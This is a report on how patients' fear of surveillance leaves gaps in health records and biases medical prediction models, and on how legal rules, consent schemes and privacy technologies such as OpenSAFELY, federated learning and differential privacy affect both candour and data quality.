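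The third assumption fails if people hide symptoms as well as diagnoses. Patients in a group that has learned to say as little as possible may say "tired" when they are depressed, while patients in another group say it when they are only tired. Shanmugam and Pierson show that PURPLE still gives a useful minimum for the difference in illness between groups, understating a real difference but not producing a false one, when the group with more illness also has the higher risk at the same symptoms. If the frightened group has less illness, that guarantee no longer applies, and PURPLE could overstate how much worse off the other group is. It also can't estimate anything about people who never seek care.

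In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) use more information from the records, including negative tests and how advanced a disease was when doctors found it. If doctors usually find one group's kidney disease at a late stage, they have probably been missing early cases in that group. The method estimates each person's likely stage of disease over time. It then fills in the diagnoses that would have appeared if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored group, and trains the model on the completed data.

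In simulations, the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 actual cases for every case an ordinary model predicted, and 1.01 for every case the corrected model predicted. When the simulated tests sometimes missed the disease, the corrected model's ratio worsened to 1.20, which was still better than the ordinary model's. On real kidney records from 123,460 people, the correction improved the ratio for patients without diabetes from 1.55 to 1.01. That result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured it against diagnoses that their own method had filled in, so a mistake in the method would have affected both the model and the test.

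The correction also suits kidney disease much better than depression. It assumes that the disease only gets worse, that a test can confirm it, and that late cases are found at the same rate in every group. Depression can go away and return, has no blood test, and may be easiest to hide from a doctor when a patient has stopped going out.

### Real models trained on incomplete records

No published study appears to have linked surveillance fear to a measured error in a medical model. *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* argues that fear makes data about immigrants incomplete and possibly biased. It cites a survey in which 12% of immigrant adults had avoided applying for food, housing or health-care assistance because of concerns about immigration status, but it doesn't test how that avoidance affects a model. The available measurements of model error come from records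 that were incomplete for other reasons.

Jeong and colleagues provide the strongest of these, because their blood tests did not depend on who went to the doctor. Of the people whose blood was in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. The researchers then used each model to choose a tenth of the people without a recorded diagnosis for testing. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range blood than models trained on the blood results, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia. Finding each case of anaemia therefore took 15 tests instead of 11, and would have taken 33 if people had been chosen at random.

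Borderline blood results don't explain the gap. Doctors may have reasonably ignored some of them, since one abnormal test isn't a diagnosis. Among people with a blood result in the anaemia range who still had no diagnosis at a repeat visit a few years later, only 26% were still in that range. But when the researchers counted only clearer cases of anaemia, the model trained on diagnoses did even worse, finding 48% fewer.

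Contrary to the expected pattern of missing diagnoses, doctors recorded anaemia more often in poorer and non-white participants than in richer and white ones, even at the same severity. For diabetes, the whole gap between the two models came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the one trained on blood results found 89%. But the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had blood results in the diabetes range. Some of those results may also be misleading, because this blood marker can run higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar. Training on more complete labels found more cases, but it also meant many more tests for non-white participants.

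Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied people who had put off care or struggled to pay for it, which is closer to care avoidance. They compared the health records of 134,513 Americans with their survey answers. For 29 of 37 conditions, patients who had delayed care or had trouble affording it were more likely to report a diagnosis that their records lacked. Among people who reported depression, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 64% of those with such problems and 60% of the others, a small difference compared with how much was missing for everyone.

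A model that predicted new cases of type 2 diabetes identified 66.4% of cases among people who had no trouble getting care, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording it and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. Adding self-reported conditions raised the figure for people who had trouble affording care to 69.4%. This suggests that asking patients directly can make up for gaps in their records. Asking might work less well for things people are afraid to admit, since drug use disorders appeared more often in the records than in the survey.

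The differences are also less certain than Zink and colleagues' narrow error margins suggest. Only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study developed diabetes, or about 310 across all the groups. With so few cases, chance could easily move each group's figure by 8 to 10 points, about the size of the gap. A low score also counted as correct for someone whose diabetes nobody had recorded, so the study can't show how many true cases the model missed.

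Information can be missing when a doctor uses a model as well as when a developer trains it. In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues tested a model that helps emergency staff decide who needs care first. The model uses each patient's list of known medical problems, where a blank can mean that she doesn't have a condition or that nobody has recorded it. When the researchers replaced the list from the patient's arrival with the fuller one from the end of her visit, the model's AUROC rose by between 0.027 and 0.058. Some of the added problems may have started during the visit, so part of the gain may come from information that staff couldn't have had when she arrived. The gain differed little by race and was slightly larger for white patients, although the researchers had expected that missing information might harm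 Black patients more.

Better training data can't fully protect a patient who withholds symptoms when a model assesses her. Even a model trained on completely honest answers would give her a low score if she said only that she was tired.

Records can be wrong as well as blank. *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) studied patients who weren't following the treatment in their records. When the researchers kept the training set at 300 patients and raised the share of such patients from zero to 90%, the models' predictions got worse and the gaps between Black and non-Black patients widened. The training set was tiny, and results might differ with a larger one. Still, this is one of the few experiments to vary the amount of misleading data directly, and someone could repeat it with patients who had withheld symptoms.

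Developers can make the gaps worse by trying to avoid them. Many use only patients with reasonably complete records, such as those with a known address or several years of visits. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues applied 19 such filters to four databases covering about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, 16 of the 19 removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white ones. Requiring six years of records left only 18% of the hospital's patients. The researchers didn't train any models on the filtered data. Someone who skips appointments for a year because she is afraid of immigration officers is the kind of patient such a filter would remove, along with the accurate records from her earlier visits.

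Few developers seem to check for these effects. *Machine Learning and Public Health*, a 2025 review, found that 11 of its 35 studies did not discuss the risk of bias and 22 discussed it only minimally. None included a fairness audit.

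## Which legal and consent rules keep people candid?

Developers can't recover most of what patients never said, so it would be better to give patients less reason to keep quiet. A legal rule helps only if it protects a patient from the third party she fears, and if she has heard of the rule and believes it. Some rules also distort the data directly, by removing certain people's records more often than others'.

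### Addiction records

American addiction clinics have to follow a stricter federal law than HIPAA. The law, *Confidentiality of records* in the U.S. Code, covers treatment programmes that a federal agency runs, regulates or supports. Without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody may use a patient's treatment records against him in a criminal, civil, administrative or legislative proceeding, and police may not use them in an investigation or to apply for a warrant. The Network for Public Health Law's *Summary of 42 CFR Part 2* (2024) quotes the aim that a treatment record should not make a patient more vulnerable than someone with the same disorder who never sought help.

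The ban applies to anyone who obtains the record from a programme or another lawful holder, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. If a clinic sends a patient's file to a hospital and the police get it there, they still can't use it to charge him. The wording also seems to cover deportation, which is an administrative proceeding. But an officer who has seen the patient's address could still use it to find him, and the patient may have trouble proving how the officer did so.

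The law's exceptions affect two groups with particular reason to be afraid. The law doesn't restrict the exchange of records within the armed forces, so it wouldn't reassure a soldier who fears the military itself. It also allows clinics to report suspected child abuse under state law. The treatment records stay protected in any legal case that follows, but that may do little to reassure a pregnant woman who fears the report itself.

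Patients would also struggle to know when the law applies. It protects a woman who tells an addiction clinic about her drinking, but usually not if she tells her family doctor. HHS's *Fact Sheet 42 CFR Part 2 Final Rule* explains that confidentiality addresses the concern that fear of prosecution keeps people out of treatment, but this rationale isn't evidence that the law works.

The law lets researchers use the records without each patient's consent as long as they never reveal who the patients are, so it need not leave gaps in research data. But from 2013 until the regulations changed in 2017, CMS removed claims with addiction codes from the Medicare and Medicaid data it gave researchers, because it read the older regulations as forbidding their release.

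In 2020 Congress changed the law on substance use disorder records so that patients can give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health-care operations. Most recipients can then pass the record on under HIPAA's rules. In return, Congress extended the ban on using records against patients beyond criminal cases, and prohibited discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing. Clinics had until 16 February 2026 to comply with the resulting regulations. Civil enforcement began for the first time that day, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Announces Civil Enforcement Program for Substance Use Disorder Records* (2026).

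### Certificates for research

Certificates of confidentiality protect what people tell American researchers. Unless a participant consents, a researcher who holds one must not hand over that person's identifiable information in any legal proceeding, even under subpoena. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has automatically issued certificates to the studies it funds that collect such information. The protection doesn't expire, and it also covers copies shared with other researchers. Researchers may still report what other laws require, such as cases of infectious disease.

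A Certificate of Confidentiality covers a study's data but not what a participant told her clinic. A model trained on research interviews could therefore learn from better-protected answers than one trained on ordinary health records, which are the more common source.

### How easily can a government take a protection back?

The broken Medicaid assurance was only a policy, so officials could withdraw it after giving reasons a court would accept. A regulation is harder to change because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments, but a court can still strike it down. In 2024 HHS barred providers from disclosing records for investigations into lawful abortions, and a federal court in Texas overturned that rule in June 2025.

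Only Congress can rewrite a statute, which makes a reversal slower and more public, but a new statute can still change the protection of old records. Congress applied its 2020 rules on addiction treatment records to any use or disclosure after a certain date, regardless of when the clinic made the record. If a man told a clinic about his heroin use in 2015, rules that didn't exist then now govern his record. This change mostly strengthened the limits on using his record against him, but a later one could weaken them. Anyone deciding what to tell a doctor has to guess what governments will do for as long as the record exists.

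### Privilege for therapists, and perhaps for chatbots

Legal privilege keeps certain conversations out of court. US federal courts have recognised a privilege for psychotherapy since 1996, when the Supreme Court reasoned that patients won't speak freely if a court might later hear what they said. States have their own versions. Arizona's covers what a client tells a behavioural-health professional, unless the client's condition shows a clear and imminent danger to himself or others, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026).

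That exception can apply to suicidal plans, which are among the most important things for a mental-health model to learn about. Privilege also gives little protection outside court. It won't stop a therapist's bill from reaching an insurer, or an employer from acting on a rumour.

The Arizona bill would make a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would have been. The state's House passed it 53 to 4 in February 2026, and in early March it was before a Senate committee. The danger exception would presumably apply to AI chats too, since the bill gives them only the protection they would have had with a human professional.

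JOLT Digest, the online companion to Harvard's technology-law journal, argues against such a privilege. Existing privileges protect conversations with people who can lose their licence and who have duties, such as a therapist's duty to warn someone a client has threatened. A chatbot has no licence and no such duties. This is a good reason not to copy the therapy privilege unchanged, but a weaker reason to offer users no protection at all, because a person's fear that a court will read her words doesn't depend on whether the listener had a licence. A legislature could put the duties on the company that runs the chatbot.

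The Arizona wording could be hard to apply. Suppose a woman spends an hour with a chatbot, describing her panic attacks, getting help with a letter to her landlord and admitting that she hit her husband. A court would have to decide which parts she could have said to a therapist in confidence. The bill also would not stop companies from selling insights from chats to advertisers. More of the surveyed British chatbot users worried about such sales than about criminal investigations.

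### What happened when states passed genetic-privacy laws

The most useful comparison of different kinds of privacy law concerns genetic tests for cancer risk. Such a test can lead to earlier treatment, but an insurer or employer might also want to know the result. Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, used 81,543 responses to a national health survey from 2000, 2005 and 2010. They compared how testing changed in states that adopted a privacy law with how it changed in other states over the same years, adjusting for factors such as age, insurance and family history of cancer.

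Miller and Tucker studied three kinds of genetic-privacy law. Consent laws require a person's informed consent before a third party can carry out a genetic test or obtain genetic information. Redisclosure laws give people control over later sharing, either by requiring consent each time or by making the data their property. Anti-discrimination laws stop insurers or employers from using people's genetic results against them. The study also included general health-privacy laws that limit disclosure. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

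| Type of law | Respondents living under one | Change in testing rate (percentage points) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic: consent | 29% | −0.45 | −0.70 to −0.20 |
| Genetic: redisclosure | 52% | +0.37 | +0.06 to +0.68 |
| Genetic: anti-discrimination | 89% | +0.08 | −0.19 to +0.36 |
| General limits on disclosure | 80% | +0.30 | +0.14 to +0.46 |

Only 0.54% of respondents had taken a test, so these changes are large by comparison. Control over redisclosure was associated with an increase in testing equal to about two-thirds of that average rate, and consent laws were associated with a decrease equal to more than four-fifths of it.

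None of the genetic laws had a significant effect on flu vaccination or HIV testing. A general shift in attitudes to health care would probably have changed those too, so this is some evidence against one. The general limits on disclosure were associated with an HIV testing rate 2.4 percentage points higher, as one would expect if people cared about who saw the result.

Fear may explain only part of the fall in testing under consent laws. Hospitals in states with these laws seem to have offered fewer tests, probably because the paperwork took time and money, so some patients had no chance to be tested. Redisclosure laws did not increase the supply of tests, which suggests that they worked by reassuring patients.

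The benefit of redisclosure laws is less certain than the table suggests. The sample included only about 440 people who had taken a test, spread over three surveys and the whole country. Miller and Tucker found almost no effect when they looked at redisclosure laws alone, and a benefit only when they also accounted for the other laws. They attribute this to many states having both redisclosure and consent laws, which pushed testing in opposite directions. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on separating the effects of two laws that often occur together.

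The study also leaves open the possibility that anti-discrimination laws help. Almost nine in ten respondents lived under one, which left few people for comparison, and the likely range for the laws' effect includes a benefit almost as large as the estimate for redisclosure.

If control over redisclosure matters most to patients, Congress took a risk in 2020 when it made addiction records easier to pass on. The new limits on how recipients can use those records may be just as valuable, but patients have to trust every recipient to obey them. Taking a genetic test is different from telling a doctor about drug use, so the comparison can only suggest how patients might respond.

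### Opt-in and opt-out

Under an opt-in rule, researchers may use only the records of people who have agreed, unlike under England's opt-out rule. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man et al., 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which people made a real choice about whether health records could be reused. Across the 13 studies that used only opt-in, 84% of people agreed. In the one study that used only opt-out, 96.8% stayed in.

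The opt-in average combines rates from 19% to 99%, and much of that variation may come from how researchers asked. About 90% of people agreed when the question was part of registration or intake, 86% when someone asked them aloud, and 57% when the request came by post. These figures come from different studies of different people, so the method of asking may not explain the whole gap.

One Australian trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning mothers to opt-in or opt-out consent. Researchers wrote to them about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Of the 564 mothers in the opt-in group, 21% opted in, while 4% of the 565 in the opt-out group opted out. The default alone would therefore have decided whether researchers got the data for about three-quarters of the mothers. This makes a low opt-in rate poor evidence that people are afraid, and a low opt-out rate poor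 evidence that they trust researchers or even read the letter.

Opt-in also tended to produce less representative data. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. In a New Zealand breast-cancer register, 13% of the women without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. Training a survival model only on the consenting women would underrepresent the most serious cases. Some of the women without recorded consent may never have received a form, so they hadn't necessarily refused.

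The result closest to mental health comes from a Dutch study of people taking lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. Those who also took antidepressants were about twice as likely not to consent. But of the 668 people who didn't consent, 567 hadn't replied. Some may have been afraid to share their records, but depression may also have kept some from opening the letter.

A German study found a bias in the opposite direction. *Health Disparities and selection bias in obtaining Broad Consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) compared 439 patients at a group practice who had agreed to general research use of their records with 4,595 others who had visited in the same year. The consenting patients were sicker. Of these patients, 76.1% had a chronic condition, compared with 51.6% of the others, and they averaged 15.0 contacts with a doctor versus 9.2.

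Staff asked for consent at the practice, so patients who came more often probably had more chances to say yes. Across both groups, about 54% of patients had a chronic illness, but a model trained only on the consenting patients would learn a rate of 76%. These figures come from a single practice, and the "others" include both people who refused and people nobody had asked. Even so, a developer couldn't assume that opt-in always leaves out the sick or always leaves out the healthy.

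The opt-out studies found fewer differences between those who stayed in and those who left. But only 25 mothers refused in the Australian study and about 79 patients in the Minnesota study, and groups this small could easily hide a bias. The English opt-out waves also show how quickly a controversy can change a stable opt-out rate. An opt-out rule probably gives more representative data when there is no controversy, but it risks a sudden loss of data if people discover a use they dislike.

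### Europe's opt-out from 2029

The European Health Data Space, a European Union law, will let researchers, public bodies and companies apply to use health records from across the bloc for purposes that include training medical AI. People will be able to opt out of these secondary uses without giving a reason, and to change their minds later.

Opting out doesn't remove a person's data from projects that already have a permit, and countries may let public bodies use opted-out records for certain purposes of strong public interest. The law also forbids anyone from using the data to turn a person down for a job, raise her insurance premium or target her with advertising. These bans protect people who never opt out, but only if regulators catch those who break them.

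The law came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use don't apply until March 2029, and those for genetic and some other data start in 2031. Nobody knows how many people will opt out. Each country will run its own opt-out system, so rates could differ widely, and a European model might learn more from patients in countries where few people opt out.

### Letting patients choose who sees what

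A patient who can hide her psychiatric notes from her dermatologist may be more willing to tell her psychiatrist everything. Researchers in Indiana let 105 patients limit which clinicians could see sensitive parts of their electronic records, such as those on sexually transmitted diseases or mental health, and followed them for six months. Clinicians could override many limits with a "break the glass" button, which recorded when they did so and for which patient. NEWS.am Medicine reports the share of patients who hid something as "close to one in two" in one passage and about 40% in another.

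Its report describes these patients as withholding information from their doctors, but a symptom that a patient hides from some staff is still in the database, where a researcher with permission could use it, unlike a symptom she never mentions. Access controls could therefore protect privacy without making training data less complete, provided the hospital doesn't also remove hidden entries from research.

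The Indiana figures show that many patients want such controls, but don't measure whether the controls make patients more candid. Testing this would require comparing what patients say with and without the controls. The override might also make the controls less reassuring. A patient who fears gossip among staff may be satisfied that every override leaves a trace, but one who fears a court order has no reason to be, because a court could still obtain a note that is hidden from staff.

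### Do privacy notices make people more afraid?

Telling people about privacy can alert them to a danger they hadn't considered. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing* (2017), the published version of Miller and Tucker's study, describes the consent laws as rules for notifying people of privacy risks and concludes that notification deters testing. In the Minnesota opt-out study that de Man and colleagues reviewed, reminders raised refusals from 2.7% to 3.2%. The increase is small, and some of it may have come from people who just needed a second letter before they responded.

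A German experiment found that the right notice can have the opposite effect. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2026), in *Privacy Fact Sheets for Mitigating Disease-Related Privacy Concerns*, asked 393 people to use a mock-up of a health-record app. Each person received an invented medical report about a broken wrist, rheumatoid arthritis, gonorrhoea or HIV, and decided whether to upload it. About half first saw a short fact sheet on how to control their data.

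In von Kalckreuth and Feufel's study, 89.2% of people who saw the fact sheet uploaded the report, compared with 77.7% of those who didn't see it. People who saw the sheet were therefore about 15% more likely to upload. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel write that the sheet made people more than four times as likely to upload, but they are misreading an odds ratio. The gain was larger for gonorrhoea and HIV than for the other two conditions, for which people were already very willing to upload reports.

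Participants had nothing at stake, because the study excluded anyone who had had one of the diseases, and the HIV test was invented, so nobody could lose a job over it. Someone with a real diagnosis might be much more sceptical of the same sheet. The sheet would also have worked just as well in this experiment if the app's security had been terrible, since participants couldn't check it. A hospital could use a similar notice to make patients more open without making them any safer.

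The content of a notice probably matters more than its existence. The German sheet was short, appeared just before the decision and described what people could do. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel cite research in which people took long, complicated privacy policies as a warning sign. A notice that describes a risk but no way to reduce it seems more likely to scare people off. That is the worry about telling Emergency Medicaid patients that ICE may see their addresses.

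If hospitals keep quiet about risks they can't remove, patients stay candid only until they find out. Suppose an honest notice makes 5% of patients hold back, while silence makes none hold back unless the truth comes out, and then 20% do. In the long run, silence gives more complete records only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. The real percentages are unknown, but court filings and journalists exposed the Medicaid transfers within months.

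## Which technical designs keep data useful without exposing people?

Technical designs can make medical data safer, whereas a privacy notice may only reassure patients. But each design keeps only certain people from seeing the data, and some make it less accurate, especially for small groups.

### OpenSAFELY sends the code to the records

Secure research environments stop researchers from taking records away, but many still let them view pseudonymised records on a remote screen. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY, considers this too risky because someone who sees these records can often work out who the patients are. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY never see an individual record.

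Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people with diabetes take antidepressants. She writes a program and tests it on dummy data, which OpenSAFELY generates at random. She then submits the program, which runs on real GP records inside the secure systems of TPP or Optum, two companies that supply records software to practices. The resulting table stays there, and she views it through a tool called Airlock. If she wants to publish it, at least two trained people first check that it can't identify anyone. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of who ran which code, and when.

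The output checkers have no direct access to the raw data either, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Some of the platform's developers can access the pseudonymised tables, which they need to build the tools. A dishonest researcher could write a program that counts the women of her neighbour's age and area who have a particular illness. She might see a count of one in Airlock before anyone had checked it, but the public log would show what she had run.

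A court order could bypass these protections, because the GP practice still has the patient's full record, with her name and address. NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services* states that practices remain the controllers of their patients' records. It also says that the service applies type 1 opt-outs but normally ignores national ones. Ignoring national opt-outs makes the data more complete, but a patient who registered one to avoid research may feel deceived if she finds out.

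Until February 2026, researchers could use OpenSAFELY only for questions about Covid-19. It then opened to other subjects, for £25,000 per project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026).

Researchers can use codes for diagnoses, medicines and test results, but not written notes, letters or images, according to *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025), a leaflet for patients. This protects people, because notes often contain identifying details, but it also hides some of what patients disclosed. If a woman tells her GP about suicidal thoughts and the GP types this into the notes without adding a code, researchers can't distinguish her from someone who said nothing.

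OpenSAFELY's design also suits tables better than AI models. Two people can check a table of counts, but not a model with millions of parameters, the numbers set during training. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can reconstruct training images from a model's released parameters. NHS England lets only anonymous, aggregated data leave OpenSAFELY, and it isn't clear that a trained model would qualify.

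### Federated learning sends the model to the hospitals

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records, which never leave the hospital, and returns the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator averages these changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process many times.

Staff at each hospital can still see its records, and a court can still order the hospital to hand them over. The coordinator has only the model and any updates it has kept, so an insider or a court could get nothing else from it. Those updates can contain traces of patients' data because the hospitals calculate them from the records. Developers can reduce this risk by adding differential privacy.

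Federated learning seems to reduce accuracy very little. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* reports that federated models with differential privacy performed about as well as standard central analysis across a range of health studies. In *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, federated models based on patients' survey answers beat models trained at a single site and roughly matched centrally trained ones. One federated model had a higher AUROC than its central counterpart (0.79 against 0.75), though its accuracy was lower.

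Federated learning doesn't correct for what patients hide, and it may make the problem harder for developers to notice. They can't look through the records and see, for example, that depression codes at one hospital halved after an immigration raid.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a published result or a trained model. Let *D* be a dataset, and let *D′* be the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. An analysis is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

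P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result from *D′* is in *S*).

Here exp(ε) is about 2.718 raised to the power ε, the Greek letter epsilon. One patient's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely if ε is 0.1, 2.72 times if ε is 1, and about 8,100 times if ε is 9. A smaller ε therefore protects people better but requires more noise. Methods for training models usually also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

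The guarantee doesn't cover what the data show about people in general. If a study finds that night cleaners are often depressed, an insurer could use that against a cleaner whose record was never in the study. A slightly noisy count of Emergency Medicaid patients in each neighbourhood could still show immigration officers where to look.

Sellers of privacy software may also overstate how well it protects people. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. It published guidelines to help organisations judge such claims (NIST, 2025).

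### Adding noise to a small count

Suppose a health service wants to publish how many patients in each of two groups have a depression code, with ε set at 0.1. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the service can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε, or 10. The table shows the published figures if the noise is exactly 10 in either direction.

| | Large group | Small group |
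|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 60 |
| Patients with a depression code | 1,000 | 12 |
| Rate without noise | 10% | 20% |
| Published rate if the noise is +10 | 10.1% | 36.7% |
| Published rate if the noise is −10 | 9.9% | 3.3% |

The large group's rate hardly changes, while the small group could appear to have almost no depression or nearly four times the large group's rate. The noise is larger than 10 about 37% of the time, and the small group's published count has a 15% chance of being negative. With ε at 1, the average noise falls to 1, and the small group's rate would usually be between 18% and 22%. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) states the general rule that noise affects a group more as its share of the data shrinks.

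Surveillance fear makes this worse. If half of the 12 depressed patients in the small group hide their illness, the records contain only six cases, and the same noise is twice as large relative to the count. Over many such groups the noise would roughly cancel out, but the counts would still be too low because of the hidden cases.

### Who adds the noise, and when

*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using differential privacy. In the central model, an organisation collects exact records and adds noise only to what it publishes. Its employees can usually see the records, hackers can steal them, and police can get them with a court order. In the local model, noise is added to each person's data before the organisation receives them, so it never has the exact records.

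For example, a phone could ask its owner whether she is depressed, send her true answer 73% of the time and send the opposite answer otherwise. That corresponds to an ε of 1. Police with a court order would get an answer that might well be false. The organisation can still estimate the total because it knows how often answers are reversed. But for the group of 60, its estimate would be wrong by about six people on average, compared with one person in the central model at the same ε.

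### What the noise costs medical models

To train a model with differential privacy, a program calculates how each patient's record would change the model, cuts any large change down to a fixed maximum and adds noise to the total. Unusual patients tend to produce the largest changes, so this can reduce what the model learns from small groups.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured the loss in performance using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained models to detect five findings, starting from models already trained on different kinds of images. The table gives the average AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is no better than chance.

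| What the model had learned from beforehand | No differential privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday images | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Other chest X-rays, without differential privacy | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |

Starting with a model already trained on other chest X-rays reduced the drop in score at the strictest privacy setting from 17.8 points to 5.1. But the best result relied on 153,255 X-rays that the researchers had used without differential privacy, leaving those patients unprotected. Protecting them as well lowered the score by about five more points. Scores fell most on small datasets. On the smallest, with 12,000 training images, the score of the model first trained on everyday images fell from 88.5 to 59.4.

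The starting point that worked best overall also gave the best result for the demographic group on which the models did worst. The study compared only sexes and three age bands, so it can't show what happens to migrants. It used X-rays, which show a shadow on the lung whatever the patient says, so it is also a poor guide to mental health, where patients can hide suicidal thoughts from a doctor.

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a 2025 review, found that most studies of fairness tested only one level of privacy, and that almost none used techniques meant to make results fairer.

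A measured improvement in fairness can mislead if developers report it without the model's accuracy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that differential privacy could narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for everyone. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* gives an example from a standard dataset unrelated to health. With ε at 0.1, the gap fell from 0.158 to 0.088, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

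### Synthetic data

To make synthetic data, a team trains a model on real records and uses it to generate invented patients with similar patterns. Researchers elsewhere receive only the invented records. The team still needs the real ones, so a court order or a hostile insider could expose them. The model may also memorise an unusual patient's record and reproduce it almost exactly. Training the model with differential privacy limits that risk but adds noise.

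*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) tested image generators trained this way and compared how much image quality fell for each demographic group. The losses varied considerably, and groups' shares of the data did not fully explain the differences. Developers therefore have to check each group separately instead of assuming that a fairly large one is safe.

Synthetic data also reproduce the gaps in the original records, however many invented patients the team generates.

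### Processing on the user's own device

An app can also keep data on the user's phone and run the model there. The company sends the model to the phone and receives nothing back, so its staff cannot see what the user typed, and it has no record to hand over under a court order. Police could still seize the phone, and a partner who knows the passcode could read the data.

If a mental-health app processes a user's conversations only on her phone, the company learns nothing from them, so they are missing from the next model's training data, as if she had opted out. The app could train a separate model on each phone, but one person's data are rarely enough to learn much from. *Learning From Others Without Sacrificing Privacy* describes federated learning as a middle ground, in which phones send model updates instead of raw data. That would let the app learn from people who would never let a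 company store their conversations, provided they believed the explanation. In an experiment, chatbot users who were shown on-device processing often misunderstood it and rated it well below the ability to delete a chat.

### Do people share more when the design is safer?

In *Patient Perceptions and Acceptance of Blockchain-Based Health Data Sharing in Oncology*, 84% of 110 cancer patients said that guaranteed anonymity and encryption would make them more willing to share their data. Only 10% trusted sharing it with the government. The 84% figure may be inflated, because asking people directly whether a guarantee would reassure them encourages them to say yes.

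Experiments that vary what people read avoid this problem. Smart and colleagues asked 698 Americans to imagine that a non-profit wanted their medical records, and described either the central or the local model of differential privacy in one of eight ways. The odds of agreeing to share were 1.46 times as high under the local model, so if half of people would share under the central model, about 59% would under the local one. Willingness did not differ detectably among the eight explanations. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) had also found that people were more willing to share under the local model when they read what each model meant for them.

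Many people misunderstand the protection, though. In Smart and colleagues' earlier interviews, two of the four people who saw diagrams of the central model wrongly said that it would keep out hackers. *I need a better description* (Redmiles, 2021) reports that people are more willing to share data when leaks are less likely, but that the descriptions companies use can mislead them.

Wang and Dubey (2024), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, tested whether simpler promises, such as anonymity or deletion after a set time, affected 494 Americans' willingness to donate their records for research. None of the promises had a detectable direct effect, and promising audits did little. Even without any promise, 89% would have donated to a non-profit, which left little room for improvement. But each combination of promise, audit and organisation had only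 about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People's expectations about how their records would be used predicted their answers better. Those who expected a non-profit to use their records only for the stated purpose had about five times the odds of being willing to donate them, and those who expected the same of a company had about three times the odds. This association may arise because trusting people give hopeful answers to both questions. Still, neither differential privacy nor federated learning restricts the purpose of a study, so explaining them may not address what people care about most.

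No experiment covered here tested whether explaining federated learning makes patients more willing to share. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that patients could lose trust if they are surprised to learn that a hospital used their records, even if the records never left the hospital. The objections to Foresight, which ran inside a secure environment, make that plausible.

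### What citizens' juries thought of OpenSAFELY

Secure research environments have been received better in public discussions. In 2021, three citizens' juries of 18 adults each spent eight days hearing evidence about three ways of sharing data during the pandemic, including OpenSAFELY, a secure research environment. All the jurors supported the decision to introduce OpenSAFELY, 77% of them strongly, and they preferred it to the other two. Morley (2021), who reported these figures in *OpenSAFELY*, was the platform's policy lead and its expert witness before the juries. The jurors also heard far more about the platform than almost any patient will.

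Larger discussions produced a more divided response. NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) describes 18 hours of workshops that 106 people completed, and separate conversations with 72 people from groups that such research often misses. Secure environments reassured most workshop participants. But many transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse still feared that someone could use their data against them, and insisted on an opt-out however secure the environment was.

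NHS England's *National engagement on data Cohort 1 Report* (2025), from an earlier round of engagement, noted that people trust the NHS's intentions more than its ability to keep data safe. Better security might help, but participants still feared data breaches at the end of the discussions.

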